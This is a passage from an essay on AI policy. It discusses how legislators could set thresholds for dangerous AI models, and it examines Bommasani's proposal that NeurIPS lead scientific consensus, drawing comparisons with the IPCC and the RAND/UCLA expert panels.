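Legislators still need someone to judge which models are dangerous. They can write a simple measure into the law, such as the computing power used in training, but this can miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends that policymakers be able to change both the measure and its value. A law could instead set the acceptable risk, the default and the duty to share evidence, and have a panel rate scenarios. The legislature would then make the political choices, and the panel could revise its ratings without a new law.

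### The NeurIPS proposal

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that researchers have many ways to produce evidence about AI and a few ways to summarise it, but no established way to reach a scientific consensus that policymakers can use. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS should provide one because it can bring researchers together and has the reputation to speak for them. NeurIPS is the largest annual AI research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

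The proposal is for NeurIPS to run inexpensive pilots, such as a year-round working group, a special track for papers that try to build consensus, and debates with surveys of attendees before and after. Bommasani gives two examples of suitable questions: which evaluations deserve trust, and which measures governments should use to decide whom a policy covers. Researchers already disagree about one such measure, computing power. Some think it is useful if governments apply it well, others think it is a poor proxy for risk, and others would use it only in combination with measures more closely tied to harm.

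The model for a threshold panel is the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors for their expertise and for a mix of countries, institutions and disciplines. The authors reach conclusions by reasoned agreement, without voting. When they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and can record alternative interpretations and dissenting comments. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. This is a working example of how to divide expert from political judgement.

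Like a panel summary that hides a lone rating of 2, the IPCC's reports can hide outlying views. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that IPCC authors concentrate on expected outcomes, where they can agree, and may leave out or play down more extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about those extreme risks. Publishing the distribution of ratings on a nine-point scale would at least let outsiders count how many panelists disagreed.

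Bommasani also responds to the objection that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope, noting that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and that its scope has always grown. Others object that AI researchers are too divided. Bommasani replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people with opposing views can still agree on better measurements or on procedures for reducing uncertainty. Both replies are reasonable for questions about tests but weaker for a biological threshold, because few AI researchers know how hard the laboratory work is. A panel on that subject would need virologists and people who study attackers. The conference also depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, but Bommasani thinks it could handle this in much the same way as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers.

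The proposal differs most from medical practice on duplication. Bommasani suggests that parallel efforts may fragment consensus. But Shekelle and colleagues could measure the reliability of the RAND/UCLA method only because they convened three panels on the same question. If NeurIPS became the only place where experts formed a view on AI thresholds, nobody could tell how much that view depended on who took part. NeurIPS could avoid this by randomly assigning volunteers to several groups, giving each the same evidence and publishing all the results. It has already tested the consistency of its own peer review, in 2014 and 2021.
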